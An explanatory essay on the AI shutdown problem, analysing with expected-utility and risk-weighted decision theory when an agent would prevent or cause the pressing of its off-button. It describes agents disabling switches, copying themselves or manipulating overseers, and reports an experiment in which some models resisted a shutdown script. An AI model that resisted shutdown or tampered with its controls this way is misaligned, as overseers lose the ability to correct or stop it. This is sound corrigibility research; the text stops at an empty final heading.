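# Risk-weighted expected utility and the incentive to tamper with a shutdown button

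## The shutdown button and why an agent might tamper with it

The shutdown problem, an open problem in AI safety and decision theory, is to design an artificial agent that works competently towards a goal, yet shuts down when people press its off-button and leaves them in control of that button. This is hard because an agent with a goal usually has a reason to keep running. The strength of its incentive, and whether it favours preventing or causing shutdown, depends partly on how the agent compares uncertain prospects. The standard account of such comparisons is expected utility theory. One rival is risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out at length in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. REU lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, or to the better ones. Such an agent may have a stronger or weaker incentive to tamper with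 its off-button than one that follows the standard theory.

### An agent with a goal and a button

Suppose an agent transcribes old letters for an archive, and its only aim is to get through as many pages as possible by evening. At noon it has done 40, and the archivists have an off-button that they may decide to press. If they press it, the day's total stays at 40. The agent has a reason to stop them because it could transcribe more pages if left on, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

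Simple systems raise no such difficulty. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could switch it off and could do nothing about it anyway. Trouble starts when an agent understands that it has a button and can affect what happens to it. It might disable the switch or copy itself to another server. It might also work on the archivists, with promises or threats or a misleading argument. (Talk of what an agent "wants" or "knows" is shorthand: all the theory needs is that the agent acts as if it had beliefs and preferences.)

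Thornley asks for an agent that meets three requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Without the demand for competence the problem would be trivial, since a machine that does nothing never resists anything.

The problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. It used the off-button as a small, formal test case and listed five requirements. Four of them correspond closely to Thornley's three, since preventing a press and causing one are separate items. The remaining one is that any further agents the machine builds should also obey shutdown commands.

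The ban on *causing* a press addresses a worry that Soares and colleagues had. An agent that wants its button pressed but cannot press it might deliberately do something harmful so that frightened people press it. The button is also supposed to carry information from people to the machine, and an agent that presses it for its own reasons defeats that purpose even if no one gets hurt. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban from his own version, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

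Soares and colleagues considered penalising tampering but thought it a poor foundation, because a penalty leaves the original incentive in place and gives the agent a reason to look for methods that the penalty's wording does not cover. Thornley adds that nobody could be confident that a trained-in dislike of tampering was general enough, or strong enough to survive an unusually tempting opportunity. Both arguments are reasons to ask where the incentive comes from instead of just forbidding the behaviour.

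There is some evidence that real systems interfere with their own shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A DeepMind team later found that telling three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance. Thorstad reads the evidence cautiously, since it comes from one harmless task and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. It is also weak evidence about whether the models were comparing probabilities and payoffs, as the theory describes.

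### Utility, lotteries and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The simplest utility function for the archive agent assigns one unit of utility per page. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes together with the probabilities the agent assigns to them, whether or not those probabilities are accurate.

Suppose the archive's scanner is unreliable. If nobody presses the button, the agent gives an 80% chance to a smooth afternoon that ends on 110 pages, and a 20% chance to a jam that leaves the total at 60. To get the expected utility (EU) of this lottery, multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results:

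0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60 = 100.

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The philosopher R. A. Briggs, a critic of REU, uses the name Eulalie for an agent that always maximizes expected utility. For now, we can assume that the archive agent is Eulalie.

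The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change Eulalie's preferences. Her preferences depend on how large the gaps in utility between outcomes are relative to one another.

### Leave, Prevent and Cause

Thornley reduces the agent's situation to a choice among three actions. The agent can *Leave* the button alone, in which case it gives probability g to a press. It can also tamper with the button, either by trying to *Prevent* a press, which lowers the probability to f, or by trying to *Cause* one, which raises it to h. Since 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1, tampering may work perfectly or change the probability only a little.

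After the choice, either someone presses the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody does and it carries on. The pressed lottery, P, is what the agent expects in the first case, and the unpressed lottery, U, is what it expects in the second. For the archive agent, P is 40 pages for certain, and U is the gamble on the scanner.

Thornley also stipulates that the action changes only the probability of a press. Preventing a press does not slow the transcription down, and once it is settled whether the button is pressed, the afternoon goes the same way whichever action the agent chose. This is unrealistic, as Thornley says, since tampering usually takes time and resources. But it isolates the incentive, because the agent's only possible reason to choose Prevent in this model is that it would like a press to be less likely.

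### Why Eulalie's value is a straight line

Write q for the press probability, whatever action produced it. Eulalie gets P with probability q and U with probability 1 − q, so the expected utility of her situation is

q × EU(P) + (1 − q) × EU(U),

which rearranges to

EU(U) − q × [EU(U) − EU(P)].

The bracketed term is constant because the action does not change P or U, so the value changes linearly from EU(U) to EU(P) as q goes from 0 to 1. For the archive agent, the value is 100 − 60q. If q is, for illustration, 0.1 for Prevent, 0.3 for Leave and 0.8 for Cause, the three actions are worth 94, 82 and 52, so Eulalie blocks the button.

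U is itself a gamble, but she would make the same choice if an unpressed afternoon guaranteed exactly 100 pages. Under Leave she faces three possible outcomes: 110 pages with probability 0.56, 60 with probability 0.14, and 40 with probability 0.3. Their expected value is again 82 pages.

The archivists could try to change her mind by adding a bonus to her utility for shutting down on command. A bonus of 60 raises the value of P to 100, and a bonus of 90 raises it to 130.

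| Utility of a pressed button | Prevent (0.1) | Leave (0.3) | Cause (0.8) | What Eulalie does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 94 | 82 | 52 | Prevents |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Has no preference |
| 130 | 103 | 109 | 124 | Causes |

A straight line has no peak in the middle, so Eulalie wants the press probability as low as possible if the line falls and as high as possible if it rises. She is indifferent only if the line is flat, which happens only when P and U have exactly equal expected utility. With a bonus of 59 she would still choose Prevent, and with 61 she would choose Cause. Soares and colleagues proved a version of this for expected utility maximisers, and Thornley's theorems extend it to a wider class of agents under certain conditions. The proposal known as utility indifference sets the bonus so that the two expected utilities are equal, but it has its own difficulties.

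The slope of the line also determines how strongly Eulalie prefers Prevent to Leave. Prevent beats Leave by (g − f) × [EU(U) − EU(P)], which in the first row of the table is 0.2 × 60, or 12 units. If blocking the button made her lose some pages whether or not the press came, she would still block it for any loss below 12 pages. Soares and colleagues instead modelled a loss, c, that the agent suffers only if it goes on working. Prevent is then worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (100 − c), and Eulalie still prefers it for any loss below about 13 pages. So a small loss does not deter her when the gap between P and U is large.

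On the flat line, by contrast, any loss is enough to deter tampering. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game. A fair coin decides whether a player wins the contents of a red box or a blue box, each holding $100. The casino offers to raise the chance of the red box to 75% if the player accepts $90 in the blue one. Accepting would lower the expected winnings from $100 to $97.50, so the player should refuse. But if tampering involves no loss, an agent that rates Prevent, Leave and Cause equally has no reason either to tamper or to refrain.

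### Where attitudes to risk come in

The line is straight because the expected utility formula multiplies utilities by plain probabilities. Reducing the chance of a press by ten percentage points is therefore worth the same to Eulalie whatever the starting chance. She gains 6 units if it falls from 90% to 80%, and the same if it falls from 10% to zero. Many people would value these two cuts differently. Someone who dislikes risk might value the second more, because it turns a likely result into a certain one.

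REU allows that attitude. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) describes the weight of an outcome as depending on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better. Equal changes in probability therefore need not carry equal weight.

Economists more often use "risk aversion" to mean diminishing marginal utility, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to value money and computing power this way, so that they would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an agent still follows expected utility theory, because it averages utilities weighted by probability. Diminishing marginal utility can alter EU(P) and EU(U), and so change the slope of Eulalie's line or even turn a falling line into a rising one, but the line stays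 straight. REU keeps the utilities of outcomes the same and changes how the agent combines them.

Risk-weighting bends the line, which might change the agent's incentive in three ways. It could change the *size* of the incentive, so that the agent would give up more or less than Eulalie would to interfere. It could change the *direction*, so that the agent tries to bring about a press that Eulalie would try to block. It could also change whether an incentive *exists*, by removing one that Eulalie has or by giving the agent a reason to tamper where she has none. An effect on size is to be expected, because bending a line makes it steeper in some places and shallower in others. The other two effects are less obvious, and they depend on what P and U contain.

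Very little published work addresses this. The clearest case is a short passage in Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) about the Off-Switch Game, a model in which a machine unsure of human preferences can let a person decide whether it goes ahead. Neth points out that agents who follow REU sometimes prefer to avoid information, and so might not defer to the person. He gives no numerical REU example, and he discusses deference, not a choice among Leave, Prevent and Cause. While going through Thornley's assumptions, Thorstad notes that Buchak challenges one of the standard axioms, but says he will not challenge the assumptions himself. Forethought mentions the family of theories that includes REU mainly to explain why it prefers diminishing marginal utility, which is not vulnerable to the usual money pumps (sequences of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss).

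Other work on shutdown changes the agent's preferences but not its attitude to risk. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that, given some further conditions, they ignore how likely they are to be shut down early and otherwise maximise expected utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes actions for blocking and causing shutdown that are much like Thornley's. It examines, as possible remedies, preferences that leave some options unranked and utilities that ordinary real numbers cannot represent. Most questions about a risk-weighted agent and its shutdown button therefore have no published answer and have to be worked out from Buchak's formula.

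## Risk-weighted expected utility: the formula and what it means

Buchak's formula builds on a slightly unusual way of calculating ordinary expected utility. If nobody presses the button, the archive agent ends the afternoon with at least 60 pages whatever the scanner does, and has an 80% chance of another 50. The expected utility is therefore 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 100, the same figure as before. REU changes only the weight on the extra pages. Eulalie multiplies the 50 by 0.8, while an REU agent multiplies it by r(0.8), where the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk.

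### The formula

Number the outcomes of a lottery from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent is sure of getting at least u₁, so u₁ counts in full. Each later term is a possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r must be continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every p, the formula gives expected utility.

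For a fair coin flip between 0 and 100, only one improvement is possible and its probability is one half, so the value is 100 × r(0.5). Eulalie values the flip at 50. Rhoda, the risk-averse agent in Briggs's discussion, has r(p) = p² and values it at 25. A risk-seeking agent with r(p) = √p values it at about 70.7. The table adds the scanner gamble and a small three-outcome lottery that Buchak uses.

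| Lottery | Rhoda, r(p) = p² | Eulalie, r(p) = p | Risk-seeking, r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100, even odds | 25 | 50 | 70.7 |
| 60 (20%) or 110 (80%) | 92 | 100 | 104.7 |
| 3 (30%), 5 (30%) or 6 (40%) | 4.14 | 4.8 | 5.31 |

All three agents agree about any outcome that is certain, since there is then no improvement to weight.

Giving each outcome a single weight, as Easwaran prefers, produces the same values. An outcome's weight is r of the probability of doing at least that well, minus r of the probability of doing strictly better. On the coin flip, Rhoda gives the bad side a weight of 0.75 and the good side 0.25, though she believes the coin is fair. Arif Ahmed, in his review of *Risk and Rationality*, applies this to a bet that wins or loses $1 on a fair coin. An agent with Rhoda's risk function who values every dollar equally would pay up to 50 cents to get out of the bet. It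 would take an extra $2 on the winning side, or 67 cents on the losing side, to make the bet acceptable.

Rhoda's risk function is convex: its graph sags below the straight line r(p) = p. It is shallow near zero and steep near one, so raising the chance of something good from 90% to certainty adds 0.19 to its weight, while raising it from zero to 10% adds only 0.01. The risk-seeking agent's function is concave. For that agent, the rise from 90% to certainty adds about 0.05 and the rise from zero to 10% adds about 0.32. A risk function can also be convex in one range and concave in another. (In Briggs's 2015 review, also titled *Risk and Rationality*, the words "convex" and "concave" are the other way round, but the formula is the same.)

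### Why this is different from diminishing marginal utility

For a single choice, diminishing marginal utility is hard to tell apart from a convex r. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Alice's reason is how much the money is worth to her, while Bob's concerns the gamble as a whole, including its minimum and how far apart its outcomes are. Expected utility theory has to represent both preferences as diminishing marginal utility.

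The two explanations have different implications across many choices. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. She turns down the first bet because gaining $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away, so the utility of an extra dollar must fall by about a tenth over that range. If this fall repeats at every level of wealth, even very large sums soon add almost no utility. Hardly anyone has preferences like that. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes the theorem as strong evidence that concave utility functions cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

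A convex r can explain why someone refuses the small bet without implying that she would also, absurdly, refuse the large one. Suppose Rhoda values every dollar equally and r(0.5) = 0.25. A coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110 is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5 to her, so she refuses it. This is cautious but not bizarre, because at any scale she will accept a coin flip that pays more than three times her stake. She will risk $1,000, for example, to win more than $3,000.

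An agent can have both traits at once, but the archive agent values every page equally, so any caution it shows must come from r.

### Relatives of the theory

The formula predates Buchak's book. Easwaran describes REU as formally identical to the "anticipated utility" that the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982. Quiggin meant to describe how people choose, while Buchak argues for how they may rationally choose. She also lets the probabilities be the agent's own degrees of belief, where Quiggin's were objective.

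Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* relates REU to two other theories. Choquet expected utility, developed by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, also starts with the worst outcome and weights each successive improvement, but it assigns weights directly to events, and these need not depend on probabilities. REU is the special case in which equally probable events always get the same weight. Cumulative prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, measures gains and losses from a reference point and treats them differently. REU has no reference point, which makes it simpler to apply to a shutdown button, because nobody has to decide whether an early shutdown counts as a loss or a smaller gain.

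### The Allais lotteries

The best-known evidence that people are not like Eulalie is a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Briggs presents the choices with three prizes, Bad, OK and Good. Here they are worth 0, 1000 and 2000 units of utility, and a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides which prize a person gets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value to Eulalie | Value to Rhoda |
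|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| L2 | 0 | 2000 | 1000 | 1090 | 990.1 |
| L3 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 110 | 12.1 |
| L4 | 0 | 2000 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

Many people choose L1 over L2 because L1 is certain. They also choose L4 over L3, because both will probably pay nothing and L4 has a bigger prize at nearly the same odds. Rhoda makes the same choices. Her value for L2 is 0.99² × 1000 + 0.1² × 1000 = 990.1.

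No expected utility maximiser can choose both L1 over L2 and L4 over L3, whatever the prizes are worth. The first choice requires 0.11 × u(OK) to be greater than 0.10 × u(Good) + 0.01 × u(Bad), and the second requires it to be smaller. With the utilities in the table, Eulalie chooses L2 and L4, gaining 90 units of expected utility each time.

Rhoda's switch comes entirely from ticket 1. Moving from L1 to L2 improves tickets 2 to 11, which is worth 10 units to her. Moving from L3 to L4 improves the same tickets by the same amount, and is again worth 10. Both moves also reduce the utility of ticket 1, which has a 1% probability, by 1000 units. This drop lowers her risk-weighted expected utility by 19.9 units in the move to L2, where it removes a guarantee, but by only 2.1 in the move to L4, where it slightly raises an already high chance of getting zero.

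This violates the Sure-Thing Principle, the rule that a preference between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. L1 and L2 have the same outcome on tickets 12 to 100, as do L3 and L4. On tickets 1 to 11, L1 matches L3 and L2 matches L4, so under the principle anyone who prefers L1 to L2 must also prefer L3 to L4. A risk-seeking agent can violate the principle too. With r(p) = √p and a Good prize worth 1030 instead of 2000, the agent prefers L2 to L1 (1004.5 against 1000) but L3 to L4 (331.7 against 325.7).

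### Dominance, and the limits on r

REU agents still obey a weaker rule, statewise dominance. If one act does at least as well as another in every state, and better in some state with positive probability, they prefer the first act. For example, if L2's payoff on ticket 1 were raised to 1000, Rhoda would choose L2 over L1, as anyone should. The rule holds because r is strictly increasing, so an improvement anywhere in a lottery raises its value.

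Ahmed thinks that this concedes too little. He argues that if dominance is attractive for single states, it should also be attractive for groups of states. Suppose someone tells Rhoda that her ticket is among the first eleven. L2 then gives her a 10/11 chance of 2000, which is worth about 1653 to her, so she prefers it to L1's 1000. If she hears instead that her ticket is among the other 89, L1 and L2 are the same. She prefers L1 before she hears, even though neither answer would make her prefer it. Ahmed calls the principle she violates event-wise dominance. Buchak replies that grouping the tickets hides a conflict. L1 is better on ticket 1 and L2 is better on the next ten, so neither act dominates when the tickets are considered one by one. As Ahmed admits, this shows where they disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement. Briggs's objection about choices made over time is based on the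 same reversal.

The requirement that r keep rising also rules out some very cautious agents. If r were zero for every probability below one, an agent would value a lottery at exactly its worst outcome, a rule known as maximin. L3 and L4 would both be worth nothing, and adding a million to the winning tickets of either would not raise its value, which violates dominance. Buchak mentions this function but excludes it.

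Easwaran keeps both extreme caution and dominance by letting r go to infinity as the probability approaches one, as −log(1 − p) does. The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so the agent always prefers the lottery with the better minimum, however good the other lottery's remaining outcomes are. If two lotteries have the same minimum, the agent compares their other outcomes in the ordinary risk-weighted way.

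Such an agent can be only moderately risk-averse when its options share the same minimum. Easwaran compares an even chance of 2 or 0 with a lottery that gives 2, x or 0 with equal probability. Eulalie is indifferent when x is 1. An agent with −log(1 − p) is indifferent when x is about 0.830, close to the 0.833 that the formula gives for Rhoda. But the two agents differ greatly when the minimums differ. The archive agent's worst outcome is a pressed button and 40 pages. With Easwaran's function, it would accept any loss to make a press impossible, so long as its worst remaining outcome stayed above 40 pages. It would give up only a limited amount to cut the chance of a press from 30% to 10%, because the minimum would still be 40.

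Easwaran also allows functions that are infinite at both ends. These leave two lotteries unranked when one has the better maximum and the other has the better minimum.

### Buchak's case that Rhoda is rational

Many people make Allais's choices, but that doesn't show the choices are rational. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory as an account of all rational preferences, alongside infinite value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities. Buchak's argument starts from the view that decision theory describes how an agent chooses means to its ends. This involves judging how much the agent wants each end and how likely each act is to bring it about. Utilities represent the first judgment and probabilities the second.

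Buchak argues that an agent's utilities and probabilities don't settle which act the agent should prefer. One act may guarantee a fairly good result while another offers a chance of an excellent one. Two people could value every sum of money identically and agree on all the odds, yet disagree about which act is the better way of pursuing money, because one cares more about securing a minimum. Expected utility theory requires both to rank the acts by their probability-weighted average utility. Buchak thinks each agent may decide how much weight to give to securing a minimum compared with the chance of doing better, and the function r represents that decision.

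REU still rules out some patterns of choice. Buchak proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, REU can represent them with a unique probability function, a unique risk function r, and a utility function that is unique apart from its scale. An observer with enough data on such an agent's choices could therefore work out its risk function instead of assuming one.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that only expected utility maximisers are rational, objects that Rhoda's valuations are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline and keep 50, where a winning bet pays 100 and a losing one pays nothing. She values the two bets at 25 each. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing, so her squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6250. Eulalie, who values each bet at 50, has a lower total of 5000 either way.

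Buchak replies that Rhoda does not *choose* anything dominated, since she declines both bets and keeps 50. Rhoda also has no reason to count all errors equally, because she cares more about being right when things go badly. Buchak adds that the value of an act measures how well it serves the agent's aims compared with the alternatives, and is not a forecast of how the act will turn out. This seems enough to defend Rhoda's choices, but Buchak accepts that it means an REU agent's valuations cannot be understood as attempts at accuracy.

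It is also hard to say what counts as an outcome. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg point out that money is really a gamble over the things it might lead to, an objection Buchak responds to in *Replies to Commentators*. If they are right, even L1 isn't certain, and the Allais choices are harder to explain as REU maximisation. Anyone analysing the off-button must similarly decide whether "the agent shuts down with 40 pages done" is a final outcome or the start of a further gamble. If the averages match, this decision won't change Eulalie's choices, but it may change Rhoda's.

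### Could Rhoda be an expected utility maximiser after all?

Pettigrew also argues that Rhoda *is* an expected utility maximiser if her outcomes are described in enough detail. In a simple version of the idea, familiar from discussions of Allais, getting nothing after turning down a certain 1000 might feel worse than getting nothing in a lottery that was always likely to pay nothing. If those are two different outcomes with different utilities, choosing L1 and L4 is consistent with expected utility theory.

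Pettigrew's version covers every REU agent. We can write the weight that Rhoda gives to an outcome as its probability p multiplied by a factor s, so an outcome with utility u contributes p × s × u to the total. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) sets out two ways of grouping this product. Buchak groups p with s, which gives a risk-adjusted weight on an ordinary utility. Grouping s with u instead gives an ordinary probability multiplied by a new utility, which Buchak writes as utility*. Because s depends on the whole lottery, utility* is assigned to an outcome together with the act that produced it.

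In the lottery that gives 3, 5 or 6, Rhoda's factors are 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its factor gives utilities* of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their probability-weighted average is 4.14, which equals the REU.

In her book, Buchak had argued that no such redescription could work. If the theorist may divide outcomes as finely as she likes and give them any utilities, almost any behaviour fits and the theory explains nothing. If the utilities instead depend on each outcome's place in the ranking, contradictions arise whenever two outcomes tie. For example, the middle outcome could be split into two, both worth 5, with probabilities of 20% and 10%. The likelier one then gets a utility* of 6 if it is listed first and 5 if it is listed second, though the order is arbitrary. Pettigrew avoided this by pooling tied outcomes before calculating their factor, which gives both a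 utility* of 5.5. Buchak accepts that this answers her original objection.

Her new objection is that utility* doesn't measure anything recognisable. In the example, the best outcome has the lowest utility*. Worse, the ranking depends on the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale. Subtracting 3 or 5 from all of Rhoda's utilities doesn't change her preferences between lotteries, but it reorders the utilities*.

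| Utilities (worst, middle, best) | Utilities* | Highest to lowest by utility* |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | middle, worst, best |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | middle, best, worst |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | best, middle, worst |

If there is a fact about which of these fine-grained outcomes Rhoda prefers, utility* cannot track it. Buchak says utility* muddles two separate attitudes, how much Rhoda values an outcome and how much she minds risk.

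Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about redescription in general, thinks critics are wrong to assume that a coarse description of an outcome, such as a sum of money, is the correct one. People care about things like politeness and regret, and he sees no reason to leave them out of the outcomes. This is a fair defence of using regret to explain the Allais preferences, but a weaker defence of utility*, which is calculated from r and need not correspond to anything the agent would recognise as a feature of the outcome.

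Both descriptions rank lotteries the same way, so the dispute doesn't affect what Rhoda will do, but it does affect which theorems apply to her. Eulalie's value is a straight line in the press probability because P and U keep the same utilities whatever she does to the button. Suppose for simplicity that an unpressed afternoon gives exactly 100 pages. On Pettigrew's description, Rhoda assigns a pressed button a utility* of 76 if she chooses Prevent, with a press probability of 0.1, and 68 if she chooses Leave, with a press probability of 0.3. She assigns an unpressed afternoon 90 if she chooses Prevent and 70 if she chooses Leave. Her action therefore changes the outcomes' utilities* as well as their probabilities, although the number of pages in each stays the same. Results about expected utility maximisers apply to her only in a form that lets utility depend on the whole gamble, and the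 straight-line argument fails in that form.

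## When both outcomes are certain: risk attitude changes the size of the incentive

Suppose the archivists repair the scanner, so that the afternoon's total is always 140 pages if nobody presses the button and still 40 if someone does. P and U are now single known outcomes, and the agent is unsure only whether anyone will press the button. Its attitude to risk can make tampering worth more or less to it than to Eulalie, but cannot remove or reverse the incentive to tamper. The formulas and figures for this case follow from Buchak's definition of REU and do not come from a published source.

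### The gain from tampering

Let D be the difference in utility between the two outcomes, here 100 pages. When the unpressed outcome is the better one, the agent is sure of 40 pages and gets another D with probability 1 − q, where q is the press probability. Its situation is therefore worth

40 + r(1 − q) × D.

Prevent sets q to f and Leave sets it to g. Subtracting the value of Leave from the value of Prevent gives the gain from Prevent:

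[r(1 − f) − r(1 − g)] × D.

The 40 cancels out, so only the gap between the outcomes matters.

If the pressed outcome is better, perhaps because the designers set a reward for shutting down too high, the agent is sure of the unpressed outcome's utility and gets another D with probability q. Cause raises q from g to h, so the gain from Cause is

[r(h) − r(g)] × D.

Both gains are positive because f < g < h and r is strictly increasing. Rhoda, Eulalie and the risk-seeking agent all want to prevent a press when U is better and to cause one when P is better.

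This agrees with Thornley's First Theorem, by which an agent that meets six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers U and Cause if it prefers P. Under the most important condition here, Better Chances, an agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers shifting probability from Y to X. Every REU agent satisfies this condition when X and Y are known outcomes, since the shift makes the better outcome more likely and changes nothing else. A lottery improved in this way stochastically dominates the original, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of utility. Easwaran cites Christian Tarsney's argument that respect for stochastic dominance might be the only property all reasonable decision theories share. If so, replacing REU with another theory of risk would not remove the incentive, as long as the agent still preferred one outcome to the other.

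The direction of the incentive can still change if the agent's view of the outcomes changes. In Thornley's model nobody tells the agent anything before it acts. Thorstad considers a version in which a person first asks it to shut down, and points out that the request is evidence that carrying on may go badly. The agent might then expect less from an unpressed afternoon, so that D shrinks or the pressed outcome becomes the better one. As long as both outcomes are still known, this would change Rhoda's choice and Eulalie's at the same point. (Thorstad's own example is a higher probability of a rare catastrophe, which makes U a gamble again.)

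### Who gains most, and when

The table gives the gain from Prevent, in pages, for four cuts of ten percentage points.

| Change in press probability | Rhoda, r(p) = p² | Eulalie, r(p) = p | Risk-seeking, r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0 | 19 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 0.35 to 0.25 | 14 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 0.65 to 0.55 | 8 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 0.95 to 0.85 | 2 | 10 | 16.4 |

Rhoda would give up the most to remove a last small chance of shutdown, because she prefers, in Buchak's phrase, to "get to certainty". The risk-seeking agent would give up the most to reduce the chance of shutdown when the button is almost certain to be pressed, so that the agent has little chance of the better outcome.

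Rhoda's gain is larger than Eulalie's whenever f and g add up to less than one. For small cuts, the risk-seeking agent's gain is larger than Eulalie's only when the press probability is above three quarters. When that probability is between a half and three quarters, both Rhoda and the risk-seeking agent have a weaker incentive than Eulalie, as the third row shows.

No risk function can weaken the incentive at every press probability, because r must rise from 0 to 1. If the press probability fell from 1 to 0 in ten equal steps, the ten gains would add up to 100 pages for every agent.

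This means we can't rely on caution to make an agent safer. People would presumably press a shutdown button rarely, and when presses are rare, Rhoda has a stronger incentive than Eulalie to prevent one. If Prevent works perfectly, Rhoda's incentive is stronger at every starting probability. For example, cutting the press probability from 0.95 to zero is worth 99.8 pages to Rhoda, 95 to Eulalie and 77.6 to the risk-seeking agent. Rhoda has the weaker incentive only when a press is likely and tampering would leave a substantial chance of one.

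For Cause, the pattern is reversed. If the pressed outcome is better by 100, raising the press probability from 0.05 to 0.15 is worth 2 to Rhoda and 16.4 to the risk-seeking agent, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 is worth 19 to Rhoda and 5.1 to the risk-seeking agent. An agent that can press its own button can make the press certain. If the press probability starts at 0.1, this is worth 99 to Rhoda, 90 to Eulalie and 68.4 to the risk-seeking agent.

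### When tampering has a cost

Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action if it strictly prefers another available one. So if tampering has no downside for the agent, it will tamper to gain 2 pages as reliably as to gain 19. The size of the incentive matters only when tampering has a downside to weigh against the gain.

Suppose that interfering with the button ruins 8 finished pages, whether or not a press follows. Taking 8 from every outcome lowers the REU by exactly 8, so an agent tampers if its gain from doing so is otherwise more than 8. Eulalie would tamper for any of the four cuts in the table. Rhoda would tamper to go from 0.10 to zero but not from 0.95 to 0.85, and the risk-seeking agent would do the opposite. For the cut from 0.65 to 0.55, Rhoda is indifferent and the risk-seeking agent leaves the button alone.

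If giving up the 8 pages fully protects against a press, Rhoda tampers when the probability of a press under Leave is above about 4%. Eulalie's threshold is 8%, and the risk-seeking agent's is about 15%.

Rhoda's restraint at high press probabilities is also less reassuring than it looks. She won't give up 8 pages to lower the probability of a press from 0.95 to 0.85, but she would give up nine times as many pages for a cut nine times as large. Lowering the probability from 0.95 to 0.05 is worth 90 pages to her, and she would have to give up only 72.

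Her restraint also depends on paying the cost either way. Time spent on the button might instead reduce only what the agent achieves if it stays on, which is how Soares and colleagues modelled the cost. The agent then compares r(1 − f) × (D − c) with r(1 − g) × D, where c is the cost, and tampers if c is below

D × [1 − r(1 − g) / r(1 − f)].

For the cut from 0.95 to 0.85, this limit is about 89 pages for Rhoda, 67 for Eulalie and 42 for the risk-seeking agent. Rhoda would give up the fewest pages when the loss fell on both outcomes, but she gives up the most when it falls only on the better one. After tampering, she gives the better outcome a weight of only 0.0225, so a loss in that outcome alone matters little to her. But tampering has also multiplied that weight by nine, from 0.0025, while only tripling Eulalie's. With these risk functions, Rhoda accepts the largest loss of this kind at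 every press probability.

Thornley calls such costs "resource-preserving reasons" for leaving the button alone, and doubts that they can keep powerful agents shutdownable. He proves in his Third Theorem that an agent with even minimal patience will in some cases accept less progress earlier to manipulate the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger sacrifices. The proof compares courses of events that are certain, which an REU agent ranks by utility alone. The theorem therefore applies to Rhoda as well as Eulalie, and making an agent more or less cautious does not exempt it.

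### A flat risk function

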